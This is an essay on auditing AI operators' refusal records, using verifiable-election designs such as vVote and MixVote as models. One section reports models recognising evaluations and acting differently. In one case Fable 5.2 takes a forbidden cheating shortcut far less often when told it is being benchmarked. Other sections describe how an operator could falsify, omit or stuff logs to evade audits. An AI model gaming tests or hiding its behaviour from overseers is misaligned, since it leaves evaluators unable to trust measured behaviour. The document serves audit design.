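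An operator could correctly handle clear cases, such as harmless requests that no reasonable policy would refuse and dangerous ones that its rules explicitly prohibit, while applying those rules unevenly to everything in between. Auditors who test only the clear cases would miss this.

A better option for unclear cases is to test for consistency. The auditor sends pairs of requests that differ in only one respect and compares the replies. Facchini (2026) used this approach in *Auditing a Moving Target* to study bias in investment decisions. Facchini gave models the same startup pitch repeatedly, changing only the founder's name, pronouns and university, and had them decide whether to invest and how much. This didn't require knowing the correct amount, because the study was about systematic gaps between otherwise identical founders. For refusals, auditors could vary the account, the language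 or the time of day instead. They would need many repetitions, because a model can give different replies to the same words; Facchini repeated each combination 25 times. A difference between two accounts might still follow the operator's rules if those rules depend on account history.

### Tests that the operator can recognize

The auditor must also keep the operator from telling test requests apart from ordinary ones. An operator that can tell them apart can log the tests honestly and falsify the rest, like a voting machine that alters only the ballots of people who never challenge it.

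The content of a test can reveal that it is a test. In Facchini's audit, each run of a model consisted of 5,400 almost identical messages about the same pitch. There is no sign that any company treated them differently, but a company could have found them with a simple text search. Realistic tests are harder to produce. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests built from recent user conversations with identifying details removed. These are about as realistic as a test can be, but only the operator has those conversations.

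Outsiders can use public conversations. OpenAI tried this with roughly 100,000 from a collection called WildChat. It had five of its recent models write a new final reply to each conversation, graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behavior, and compared the rates with its best estimates for real traffic. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations may miss current failures because people use AI differently now than when many of the chats took place. A distrusted operator could also download the collection and search it for matches to incoming requests, so auditors would have to rewrite the conversations or collect new ones from volunteers.

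An account opened last week and used only for borderline chemistry questions can be just as revealing, because it doesn't look like a typical customer's. The provider may also treat it differently if its requests trigger an account-wide check like OpenAI's, and the audit would then have changed what it was trying to measure. Spreading the tests over many established accounts, a few requests at a time, would reduce both problems but cost more.

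Imperfect disguises still have some value. If the operator recognized nine out of ten tests, 10,000 tests would be only as effective as 1,000 unrecognized ones, and the chance of finding a false entry in the example above would fall from 95% to 26%. If the operator recognized all of them, the chance would be zero, and the auditor would have no way of knowing this.

### Models that suspect a test

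Even if the operator can't spot the tests, the model may identify a conversation as a test and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to identify tests evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

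A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. We can also infer little about refusals from the 96% without knowing how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use. If the two rates were equal, suspicion alone would not make tests unrepresentative.

There is some evidence that test awareness affects a model's behavior. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, awareness changed those choices. Without that information, a reader can't correct the test results for awareness.

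In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice measured one such effect directly, using a programming task that tempts models to cheat. With the normal prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is very tentative, according to peralice, who did the work in a couple of days and reported the comparison for a single environment, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is unlikely to be due to chance.

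Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct, and worsened them if it was wrong. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behavior.

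An audit could therefore overstate or understate how often a model refuses. If the model treats a borderline medical question as a test of whether it gives out dangerous information, it may refuse, although it would have answered a nurse. If it treats the same question as a test of excessive caution, it may answer more freely than usual. In both cases the measured refusal rate would be wrong even if the operator were honest.

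The model's suspicions would affect the log check less, because the operator's servers write the log entry, and whether that entry matches the reply doesn't depend on why the model refused. Those suspicions are also unlikely to affect classifiers that block a request before the model starts answering. An audit could therefore give good evidence that the operator records refusals correctly but poor evidence of how often the model refuses real users.

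### Models that change behind the same name

Voters can challenge a voting machine until the polls close, when its work ends. An AI model may stay in service for a year or more, and the operator can change it at any time. Facchini's audit is unusual because it tested the same model again after a year. It covered models from five companies, using a total of 248,400 API calls in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

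Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired by the second and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 could be tested again under the same name. The date in the name identifies a fixed version, and the prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the model's biases had changed. The extra money it gave founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 a year later, and an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names disappeared.

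Facchini measured nine effects, and a joint test found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. A repeat five weeks later gave an elite-university gap of 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026, so random variation between runs does not obviously explain the earlier drop. The 2025 records lack the field in which the service names the model that answered, so identifying the model in that round depends on the code that Facchini ran.

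A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, changed faster. Its elite-university gap grew from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, and this change did pass the strict test. With only one repeat per model, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was a lasting change and how much was variation between runs.

The study measured investment decisions, not refusals, but the documents Facchini collected suggest that refusals may be even less stable. Anthropic promises that named versions of its models will stay fixed, but it excludes routing, safety filters and default settings, which produce many of the refusals. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, so a refusal rate measured in June might no longer have been accurate in July.

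Providers sometimes replace the model itself. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to the newer gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but according to Facchini, the model's responses do not reveal the switch. An auditor who missed the announcement could attribute the new model's refusals to the old one.

Facchini recommends that every response include the model version and that auditors repeat their tests whenever the model changes. For refusals, recording the model version alone would not be enough, and the operator would still supply that record, so auditors could not rely on it to know when to test again. They would have to keep sending test requests for as long as the model was in use.

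## Victoria's 2014 election: receipts, a public list and missing requests

An auditor can use test requests to see how an operator records the auditor's own traffic, but not whether the log contains everyone else's requests. Only the people who sent those requests can check that. The vVote system let voters make the equivalent check for their ballots. Victoria's electoral commission used it in the Australian state's November 2014 election. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2018) describes this as the first state-level political election anywhere with an end-to-end verifiable system in its polling places.

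### From the candidate list to the public list

Suppose Omar votes with vVote. An official marks his name off the electoral register, and a printer produces a candidate list with a serial number. The names are in a random order that differs between lists. The system has already published an encrypted version of this order under the same serial number, so if the printer changes the order, the printed list won't match the published one.

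Omar can now test the list or use it to vote. If he tests it, the printer has to prove that the printed order matches the encrypted one. As in Helios, he can't vote on a list he has tested, so he gets a new one.

To vote, Omar enters his preferences on a tablet, which prints them on a separate sheet. If his list reads Chen, Abbott, Brown and he ranks Abbott first, Brown second and Chen third, the sheet shows 3, 1, 2. He checks the two papers side by side, then shreds the candidate list. The other sheet is his receipt. A stranger who finds it can't tell which names the numbers belong to.

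The receipt also carries a digital signature from the servers that accept votes, which commits them to publishing the vote. More than two thirds of the servers (five out of seven, for example) must cooperate to produce it. Omar should check the signature with a phone app before he leaves. If he goes home with an unsigned receipt and his vote never appears, he will know something went wrong but won't be able to prove it. The signature also protects the authority, because nobody can support a false complaint with a receipt the servers never signed.

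The servers publish the accepted votes on the public bulletin board once a day. Under the design in *vVote*, a hash of the contents also goes out through another channel, such as a newspaper or the radio, so everyone can confirm they have the same list. At home, Omar looks up his serial number and checks that 3, 1, 2 is listed beside it. After the election, servers shuffle and decrypt the votes and publish proofs that they did so correctly. The commission then prints the decrypted votes and adds them to the paper count.

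### What happened in the election

Victoria had 3.8 million registered voters, but very few could use vVote. The commission offered it at 24 centers in the state, but only to particular groups, such as blind voters and people who needed a language other than English. It also offered vVote to everyone who voted at the Australia Centre in London. The system collected 1,121 votes, 973 of them in London.

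These voters checked more often than usability studies of other systems would suggest. About half of those surveyed in London said they had compared the two sheets, and about 40% said they were likely to look up their receipt online. The commission counted around 150 look-ups, equal to 13% of the votes. Nobody complained of a missing or altered vote.

Burton and colleagues used the look-ups to estimate the chance that fraud would have been detected. The closest race, in Prahran district, was decided by 41 votes, so an attacker would have had to change at least 21. If 13.4% of voters checked, the chance of catching at least one change was 1 − 0.866²¹, or about 95%. This assumes that each look-up came from a different voter and that people in Prahran checked as often as voters elsewhere. But Prahran may not have had 21 electronic votes to change, since 1,121 votes across 88 districts is an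 average of only 13 per district.

More seriously, the commission didn't tell voters they could test the candidate list, because it feared confusing them. If a rigged printer had swapped two names on Omar's list, his receipt would have matched the list and appeared correctly on the board, but his vote would have gone to the wrong candidate. *vVote*, by the system's designers, had stated that if voters at a polling place do not know about this test, all the votes cast there lack supporting evidence. The commission audited many of the encrypted lists before voting began, but those audits could not show what the printers later put on paper.

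The London site was also offline for about 14 hours in total over two weeks. Officials cancelled six electronic votes, apparently because of network trouble, and those voters used paper instead. Many electoral divisions had too few electronic votes to publish without endangering privacy, so nobody could verify those votes. The system required two thirds of its servers to cooperate, but the commission housed all of them itself, which weakened that protection. Burton and colleagues recommend keeping the servers in separate places.

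More than half of the voters surveyed wrongly thought that someone who saw their receipt could learn how they had voted. The survey also found no sign that people who distrusted electronic voting checked more than others. Ronald Wen and Richard Buckland argued in a submission to the parliamentary inquiry after the election that vVote was too complex and relied too heavily on verification instead of preventing failures, according to *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018).

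### A receipt for every request

An AI version would need software on the user's side that the operator does not control. This software would choose a long random number for each request and send the two together. The operator would return the reply with a signed receipt containing a serial number, an outcome such as "answered", "refused" or "fallback", and a hash of the request, the reply and the random number. Each night the operator would publish all the day's entries in this form, without the text of the requests or replies. The software would look up its own entries, and anyone could count the refusals.

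Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a format that could supply much of this receipt, a signed object attached to each API response that ties the response to the request. The random number, which keeps outsiders from guessing short requests, is optional in that format. Customers can also mark the signed object as required, and a service that can't provide it should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Guan acknowledges that a dishonest operator's signature proves only that the operator signed, but that is enough to catch omissions. If the operator refuses Ruth's request and leaves it off the list to lower its refusal rate, Ruth can show anyone the signed receipt as proof. The operator could still avoid being caught by never giving her a receipt, a problem that the voting system MixVote tries to solve.

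The web already has a system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, and the companies that issue certificates are required to submit them to public logs. Each log replies with a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. According to *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), most browsers never check whether the log kept its promise, because asking about a certificate would reveal which site the user visited.

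vVote voters download the whole batch that contains their entry, so they don't reveal which entry is theirs. An AI operator has already seen the user's request, so looking up a single entry would reveal less, but it would still show the operator who checks. For a service with a billion requests a day, a day's hashes alone would take up about 32 gigabytes. A hash tree, which combines the entries in pairs until a single hash remains, would let the operator prove that an entry is on the list with only about 30 hashes, or one kilobyte. The user's software would have to ask for that particular entry, so it would be better to ask an independent organization that keeps a copy of the list than to ask the operator.

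### How many omissions users would notice

The detection formula for challenged ballots also works for missing entries. Suppose the operator omits 300 refused requests, each from a different user. If 1% of users check, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If 0.1% check, the chance falls to 26%.

AI users could in principle do far better than voters, because a program can do the checking. But Google's Chrome browser checks certificates on only one in 10,000 connections, as the Chrome engineer Chris Thompson explained in Lehmkuhl (2024), *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. At that rate, users would have a 3% chance of noticing the 300 omissions, and the operator would have to omit about 30,000 requests before the chance reached 95%. Chrome's checks have caught certificates missing from logs whose operators had promised to include them, but Thompson's colleague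 Joe DeBlasio wrote in the same exchange that the checks work for monitoring unintended failures and aren't effective against a targeted attack.

The chance of detection also depends on how many customers are affected. If the 300 requests came from three companies sending 100 each, and each company checked either all its entries or none, a 1% checking rate would give only a 3% chance of detection (1 − 0.99³). An operator that omitted one sensitive kind of request might well deceive only a few customers, since Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to be similarly concentrated.

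### When the operator can predict who checks

As with challenges, these calculations fail if the operator can predict who will check, which may be easy in a polling place. Benaloh and Lazarus (2011), in *The Trash Attack*, point out that poll workers could collect the receipts that voters throw away and alter the matching votes. If 5% of voters check, ten randomly chosen alterations have about a 60% chance of escaping notice, while ten alterations to votes with discarded receipts will almost certainly escape notice.

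An AI operator would have even better information, because it could see which accounts request receipts, which have looked up entries before and which customers have left. It could then omit requests only from people whose apps keep no receipts, and nobody would notice.

Benaloh and Lazarus suggest that each receipt include a hash of the previous receipt from the same machine. Then anyone who checks a receipt also checks all the earlier votes on that machine. If an official deletes Ruth's vote in the evening, a later voter's receipt no longer matches the list, even if Ruth never checks hers. This doesn't stop an insider who can change both the vote and the hash before the next voter arrives. An AI operator is always in this position, since its servers can leave a request off the list at the moment they refuse it.

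A better defense would be for users' software to wait until the operator has published the list, then check entries at random. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, the auditor similarly behaves like any other user until it has received the reply and the operator's commitment, and only then reveals itself and demands a proof. But random selection protects only people who have the software. Unless the software became common, for instance by being built into browsers and developer tools, the operator would still know whose requests it could safely omit.

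### Different lists for different people

Even if every user checked, the operator could show Ruth a list that includes her refusal and give a regulator another list without it. Ruth would find her entry, and the regulator would calculate a refusal rate that was too low.

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, notes that security definitions typically assume an honest bulletin board. This assumption can hide weaknesses. *Fixing the Achilles Heel of E-Voting* drops the assumption and presents new attacks on three well-known voting systems, Belenios, Civitas and Helios. The attacks violate some of the systems' central security claims.

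vVote's answer, the hash in a newspaper, would also work for an AI operator. If Ruth and the regulator held two different hashes that the operator had signed for the same day, they could prove that it had cheated. But they would have to compare them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a public log for the actions of AI agents in which independent witnesses also sign the log's hashes. Witnesses who compared notes could keep the operator from showing people different lists, but they could not tell whether a list was complete.

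*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a user's own devices make the comparison. A phone and a laptop exchange signed hashes of the account's conversations, which exposes a server that shows them different histories. Xing and colleagues argue that public logs are a poor fit for private chats, partly because users delete conversations and edit earlier questions. VCT therefore keeps a separate record for each account, signed by both the user and the server. This could protect Ruth's own history, but an outsider can't calculate a refusal rate from these private records.

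### Two users, one entry

Researchers call it a clash attack when an authority gives two voters the same pseudonym, as it did earlier with Ruth and Lena. A corrupt vVote printer could try this by giving several voters the same candidate list and serial number. The attack would work only if those voters all voted the same way, and the printer would have to choose them before knowing their votes.

In some elections, such matches are easy to find. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes a clash attack on a neighboring state's internet voting system, in which the attacker gives a voter the login details of an earlier, like-minded voter. Australian parties hand out cards that recommend a full ranking of the candidates, and studies in Victoria found that about 40% of voters follow them exactly. *Trust Implications of DDoS Protection in Online Elections* (2017) examined Western Australia's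 2017 election, in which all voters' connections passed through the security company Incapsula. An attacker with access to Incapsula's systems could have linked voters to their ballots and used this to pick matching voters more accurately.

An AI operator wouldn't need to guess which requests match, because it sees every request before it issues a receipt. Many requests are identical, since companies reuse templates and people copy popular prompts. The answers to identical requests usually differ in wording, which would expose a clash. Refusals are the easiest entries to merge because two of them may be exactly the same, especially if a classifier returns only a marker and a category.

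Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests and refuses 100, including 40 copies of the same prompt from different users. If it points those 40 users to the same entry on the public list, the list shows 61 refusals. *D-DEMOS* (2015), a design for internet voting, notes that giving *y* voters the same serial number leaves *y* − 1 empty places for invented votes. The operator could likewise fill the 39 empty places with invented answers. The list would still have 1,000 entries, but its refusal rate would be 6.1% instead of 10%.

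In D-DEMOS, each voter randomly picks one of two versions of the ballot, and the clash stays hidden only if all of them pick the same version. For 40 voters, the chance of that is (1/2)³⁹, or less than one in 500 billion. The random number in the AI receipt would similarly make two users' entries differ even if their requests and replies were identical, provided that the users' software chose the numbers. If the operator's app chose them, it could give both users the same number.

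### Invented requests and the missing voter roll

An operator can also add invented requests without merging any real ones. Suppose its model wrongly refuses 500 out of 10,000 requests, a failure rate of 5%. If the operator adds 40,000 invented requests that the model handled correctly, the rate falls to 1%. Every real user still finds the correct entry, everyone sees the same list, and anyone who recalculates the rate gets 1%.

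Cryptography alone doesn't prevent this in vVote either. A corrupt printer and tablet could together add votes, and so could enough of the servers that sign votes. vVote relies on officials to compare the number of names marked off the register in each division with the number of votes on the board. *Towards Verifiable Remote Voting with Paper Assurance* (2021) states the general requirement that the public must be able to tell whether a voter's identifier belongs to an eligible voter.

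AI services have no equivalent of the electoral roll. The closest thing is the list of customer accounts, but the operator keeps that list and can add accounts to it. Even a reliable list of users would limit stuffing much less than a voter roll does, because each voter has one vote but a user can send any number of requests. One customer friendly to the operator could send 40,000 genuine, harmless requests in an afternoon.

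Payment records could provide a second count. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a design for verifiable billing of AI use in which the provider and the party it settles accounts with both keep a signed receipt for each call. An auditor could compare the published list with monthly totals reported by business customers. The operator would have to assign any requests it invented to particular customers, whose reported totals would then not match the list. It could assign them to a shell company instead, but would then need to fake the payments too. This check wouldn't work for free users, who leave no payment record, or for subscribers who pay a flat fee.

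An independent body could give each of these users one digital key for signing requests. An auditor could then count people instead of requests and report, for example, what share of users had received at least one wrongful refusal. The 40,000 invented requests would no longer dilute the result unless the operator also invented people to send them.

Users would then lose their anonymity. Someone who asks about an abusive partner or a crime at work may do so only because the service doesn't know who they are. The keys could hide users' names from the operator, but users would still have to identify themselves to the body that issued the keys, and counting each person once would require linking that person's requests. The receipts could also endanger a user whose partner or employer demanded to see them, a risk also studied in research on coercion in elections.

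An operator could keep anonymous access and publish separate figures for registered and anonymous users. Invented requests could then distort only the anonymous figure. But outsiders would have no reliable figure for anonymous users, and the operator might refuse them more often because it knows nothing about them.

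## MixVote: proving that the operator received a request

A signed receipt lets a user prove that the operator left a request off its public list, but the user first has to get the receipt. Suppose Ruth sends a request and sees only "network error". She says the operator ignored her, and the operator says nothing arrived. Connections sometimes fail, so either could be telling the truth.

An operator could exploit this to lower its reported refusal rate. If it receives 1,000 requests and would normally refuse 100, it can refuse 40 openly and let the other 60 time out. The public list then shows 940 requests and 40 refusals, a rate of 4.3% instead of 10%, and every receipt matches the list.

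Elections have the same problem. Bernhard and colleagues call a voting system collection accountable if any voter who finds her vote missing already holds evidence that would convince an independent party. In 2017 they listed as an open problem whether a system could settle every dispute with evidence it produces itself. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) identifies the assumptions needed to settle disputes over missing and invented ballots, and analyzes a voting system called MixVote as an example.

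### What a fair verdict requires

Suppose Omar says he cast a ballot, but the authority's public list doesn't include it. Or suppose he says he stayed at home, but the list shows a ballot in his name. If the authority records a different ballot from the one he cast, both disputes arise at once. Basin and colleagues leave out voters who can't cast a ballot, for example because they never received their login details.

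A system can settle these disputes fairly if it offers four guarantees:

- If an honest voter checks the list and his ballot is missing, he can convince anyone that the authority is at fault.
- If an honest voter finds a ballot that he never cast in his name, he can do the same.
- By the end of the election, every honest voter who cast a ballot either has it on the list or has evidence against the authority. Basin and colleagues call this timeliness. The complaint itself can come later.
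- Nobody can produce convincing evidence against an honest authority.

Timeliness matters because a voter may still be waiting for a confirmation when the polls close, and so never get to check the list.

The verdict may depend only on the public list, evidence that someone can produce, and messages that observers saw. Motive does not affect it, so an authority that loses a ballot through a software error is as much at fault as one that deletes it on purpose.

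### Why silence is hard to prove

Suppose Omar either sends his ballot over a private connection to a dishonest authority that ignores it, or sends nothing and complains anyway. In both cases, everyone else sees a list without his ballot and a voter who says it should be there. Any rule based on this shared evidence must therefore give the same verdict in both. Blaming the authority would let a lying voter convict an honest authority, while clearing it would leave an honest voter with no remedy.

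If the network drops Omar's ballot, timeliness requires evidence against the authority even when everyone has acted honestly.

Better channels can solve both problems. A reliable channel always delivers its messages. An undeniable channel does this and also lets third parties see that the sender sent the message and the recipient received it.

Basin and colleagues proved that timely dispute resolution requires the assumptions of at least one of seven arrangements, each minimal in that weakening any one assumption makes the guarantee impossible. For each arrangement, they also gave a simple protocol that provides the guarantee, and they verified it with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols. All seven arrangements need a reliable path from the voter to the authority, so any machine in between must at least pass on what it receives, but they differ in where the evidence comes from.

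| Route of the ballot | Source of the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Through a ballot box or separate machine | Observers see the ballot go from there to the authority | Witnesses watch the ballot box and follow its contents to the count |
| Through a separate machine | Observers see the voter submit the ballot | Witnesses at a polling station watch voters scan their encrypted ballots |
| Through a separate machine | Everyone trusts the machine's own record | A trusted voting machine stores every ballot |
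| Through a separate machine | The authority always replies, and the reply reaches the voter | An online voter tries several computers, or finally a polling station, until a confirmation arrives |
| Through a separate machine | The authority always replies, and observers see the reply | The authority's confirmations appear on a public ledger |
| Directly from the voter's trusted device | Observers see the ballot reach the authority | The device posts encrypted ballots on a public ledger |
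| Directly from the voter's trusted device | The authority always replies, and the reply reaches the device | People vote online with devices that everyone trusts |

With a witnessed ballot box, Omar casts his ballot in front of observers from rival parties, who stay with the box until the count. If his ballot is later missing, they can confirm whether he cast it or never came. The model assumes that every honest party can see what happens, but in practice the box would only need enough credible witnesses.

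A trusted voting machine replaces the witnesses with a stored record. This is convenient, but a corrupt machine could erase Omar's ballot or record a complaint that nobody made, so the record settles a dispute only if both sides trust the machine.

Omar's device posts his encrypted ballot to a public ledger, and many parties keep copies of the ledger. Anyone can see that the ballot arrived and when, but not how he voted. If the authority leaves the ballot out of the official list, the ledger proves the omission.

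Neither encrypting the connection nor giving the voter an extra offline device helps with timeliness, because neither shows outsiders whether a message arrived. Elections need such protections for other reasons, including privacy.

### How MixVote settles disputes

In MixVote, each voter has an offline device with a private signing key. The matching public keys are on the bulletin board next to the list of eligible voters. Omar enters his vote on his device, which encrypts it and signs the result. He passes this ballot to any available computer, perhaps by scanning a code from the device's screen, and the computer forwards it to the authority.

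The authority checks that the signature belongs to an eligible voter who hasn't voted yet. It then adds the ballot to its list and sends the same ballot back with its own signature. After voting ends, it publishes the list, then shuffles and decrypts the votes as vVote does.

Anyone can apply two tests for fault by the authority. It is at fault if someone holds a ballot that it signed but left off the list, or if the listed ballots don't all carry signatures from different eligible voters.

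As with vVote's receipts, the signed confirmation lets Omar prove an omission and protects an honest authority from false complaints. If he didn't vote, he can't prove that he sent nothing, but he doesn't need to, because the authority can't forge his device's signature. Since the confirmation contains only an encrypted vote, Omar can't use it to show a vote buyer how he voted.

*Ballot stuffing and participation privacy in pollsite voting* (2022) criticizes an earlier design for polling places that lacks this protection against invented ballots. In that design, a voter can't prove to others that someone inserted a fake ballot in her name, which also lets voters discredit an election with false claims of stuffing.

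MixVote's timeliness depends on the authority always replying to a valid ballot, even if it is dishonest in other ways. If the authority can stay silent, a voter who already has a confirmation is still protected, but one without a confirmation has only his word against the authority's. Improved Bingo Voting has a similar weakness. *Privacy Preserving Dispute Resolution in the Improved Bingo Voting* (2020) found that the system's dispute resolution worked if the voting authority was honest, which is what voters in a dispute doubt.

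*DiReCT Voting* (Martin-Navarro, Larriba and López, 2026) describes a newer design that avoids part of this assumption. A voter first posts a request on a public board, asking the authority to certify an encoded ballot without seeing the vote. The board timestamps the request, and the authority has to answer there. If answers normally take up to five minutes, the election might set a limit of 15 minutes. If no answer appears by then, anyone can see that the authority failed to respond. A voter who never posted a valid request can't claim that the authority ignored one.

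The next step is harder to make public because voters cast their ballots anonymously. They split each ballot into pieces and send these to the competing parties, which post receipts. A voter whose receipt doesn't appear knows something went wrong but can't prove it. The system therefore dismisses every complaint about blocked casting and has the voter try another party. This works if at least one party cooperates, but the party that blocked the ballot goes unpunished.

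### The same test for a chat service

The theorem covers voting protocols and doesn't prove anything about AI services, so what follows is an analogy. But the same problem arises when an AI operator doesn't respond. If Ruth says the operator ignored a request she sent over a private connection, outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether she never sent one.

Suppose Ruth uses the operator's own app. The app should forward her request, but the operator wrote it and can change it with an update, so it could drop the request before it leaves her phone. Because the connection to the server is encrypted, Ruth's internet provider can see data moving but cannot tell whether the server accepted a complete request. The operator also controls any chat history on its servers. A confirmation would have to come back through the same app, and assuming that the operator always sends one would rule out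 the failure she is complaining about.

The service therefore does not meet the conditions for any of the seven arrangements. It also lacks the honest public list that they all depend on.

A deployed model also has no closing time, so each request would need its own deadline. An AI agent may work on a task for hours, but a server can confirm within seconds that a request has arrived. The operator would do better to send this confirmation before processing the request rather than with the reply. If the only receipt comes with the reply, the operator already knows that it is refusing when it decides whether to sign it.

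Even with an early confirmation, the operator could read each request first and ignore those on certain subjects. Ruth's software could prevent this by sending only a hash of the request, waiting for the operator to sign it, and then sending the text. But the operator could then say that the text never arrived, and the same dispute would arise over this second message.

With Guan's format for signed API responses, the operator can sign checkpoints while it sends an answer. If the connection fails partway through, the user still has proof that the operator received the request and began to answer. If the operator sends nothing, the user has no checkpoint to use as proof.

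### A client, a relay or a public submission point

With an independent app, Ruth would no longer have to trust the operator's software to forward her request. The app need not add noticeable delay, and if it stores its records on her phone, its developer never has to see them. But those records would convince nobody else, since Ruth could have edited them. Even a signed log from a reputable developer would show only that the app sent the request. If auditors treated that as proof of receipt, they would blame an honest operator whenever the network failed to deliver a request.

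Such apps could still reveal a pattern. If 3% of biology requests timed out but only 0.2% of cooking requests did, auditors would have good reason to suspect a hidden filter once they had ruled out technical causes, such as biology users sending longer documents. But the pattern wouldn't show whether the operator received Ruth's request.

A relay, an independent server between the user and the operator, could collect stronger evidence. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* describes a billing design in which a broker relays calls from a customer's software to a model provider. The broker signs each call when forwarding it, and the provider checks the call and adds its own signature. If the final bill omits a call, either the broker or the provider can submit the doubly signed record directly to the auditor.

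The delay is small. In tests with five models, everything apart from running the model took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, and the system handled between 94.4% and 107.4% as many requests as one without these checks. But the guarantee covers only calls for which signed evidence exists. If an operator refuses to sign, the only evidence is the relay's own record. This becomes the trusted-machine arrangement if everyone believes that record and the connection from the relay to the operator is reliable. A relay run by a competitor probably wouldn't qualify.

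Using a relay also reduces privacy somewhat. Ruth's software could encrypt the text so that only the operator could read it, but whoever runs the relay could still see who sent requests, when, and roughly how long they were. Without encryption, the relay would also hold a second readable copy of everything its users asked.

A public submission point would come closest to an undeniable channel. Ruth's software would post her encrypted request on a public ledger, and the operator would have to post a signed response by a deadline. The ledger would have to carry the encrypted request itself, because if it carried only a hash, the operator could again claim that it never received the text.

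Martin-Navarro and colleagues estimate that a certification request and its response together take up about 4 kilobytes on the public board. A service that handled a billion ordinary requests a day this way would need about 4 terabytes of new public storage daily, and more if prompts were long. Each request might also have to wait for the ledger to accept it. Everyone could see when an account was active. The encrypted text would remain public, so someone who later obtained the operator's key could read it.

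Using the ledger only when the normal route fails would make more sense. If one request in 10,000 went to the ledger, it would need about 400 megabytes a day instead of 4 terabytes. Ruth would send her request normally, wait a minute for confirmation, and post it on the public ledger if none came. The operator could then answer or refuse, but failing to respond would count against it.

This would prove only that the operator received her second attempt. The operator could respond promptly on the ledger and still insist that the first attempt never arrived. Her refusal would enter the count, but if most people gave up after a "network error", most of the 60 timed-out requests in the earlier example would still be missing.

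### False accusations against an honest operator

A complaint about an ignored request is easy to make up, so if auditors believed every complaint, a competitor with 1,000 accounts could ruin an operator's record in an afternoon. But if they dismissed every complaint that lacked evidence, as Martin-Navarro and colleagues do for blocked ballots, an operator could ignore people without consequences.

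Small groups can have people settle disputes. *Phrase-Verified Voting* (2021) describes a design for remote votes in small organizations, with an adjudication panel that hears complaints filed within a set period, such as 48 hours. Some fraudulent claims can't be resolved, according to the paper, and nobody used the panel in the elections it describes. A panel could perhaps consider a few serious disputes about an AI service, but not thousands of alleged timeouts a day.

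*Where Did My Tokens Go?* suggests a more cautious verdict for disputes that reach a public ledger. If the challenge and its deadline are on the ledger, a reviewer can check whether the response came in time. If evidence is missing, the audit is "incomplete", which is not a finding of fraud. One outage therefore wouldn't label an operator a cheat, though an operator with a high share of incomplete audits would still need to explain them.

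Genuine evidence can also support a false complaint. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* considers giving mail voters evidence they could use in a dispute. A voter who marked one choice and then switched to another could use evidence of the first mark to accuse an honest authority. Similarly, Ruth could send a request, receive confirmation that it arrived, press "stop", and then complain that she never got an answer. To defend itself, the operator would need a cancellation message signed by her software.

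Attackers could also flood a public submission point with more requests than the operator could answer before the deadline. MixVote's authority has to answer only one valid ballot per eligible voter, and anyone can check which ballots are valid. An AI operator would need to reject requests that exceed a customer's usage limit, but if it alone decided which requests were valid, it could reject those on unwelcome subjects by calling them invalid. Outsiders would need a rule they could check, such as one requiring the operator to respond to every request that is signed by a paying account and within a published daily limit. The rule would also have to count policy blocks returned as API errors as refusals.

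Finally, a user may deny having sent a request that the operator logged, for example after the operator closes the user's account over a request for malware. If the user's software signed every request together with a fresh random number, the operator couldn't invent a request or log the same one twice. MixVote doesn't need such a number because each voter has only one vote. The user's software would have to keep the signing key out of the operator's reach, since an operator whose own app held the key could sign anything in the user's name. Signed requests would also protect an honest operator from false denials, but users who had asked something sensitive could no longer credibly deny it to anyone who obtained the signed copy.

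## Texas's 2026 audit: random samples and the count of what should be there

Receipts and public submission points help individual users prove what happened to their own requests, but they don't show whether an operator's claims about all its requests are true. Reading a million transcripts to check those claims would be slow and expensive. Election officials use a cheaper method for paper ballots, called a risk-limiting audit. They read a random sample of ballots by hand and keep drawing more until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won or have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit confirms a wrong result.

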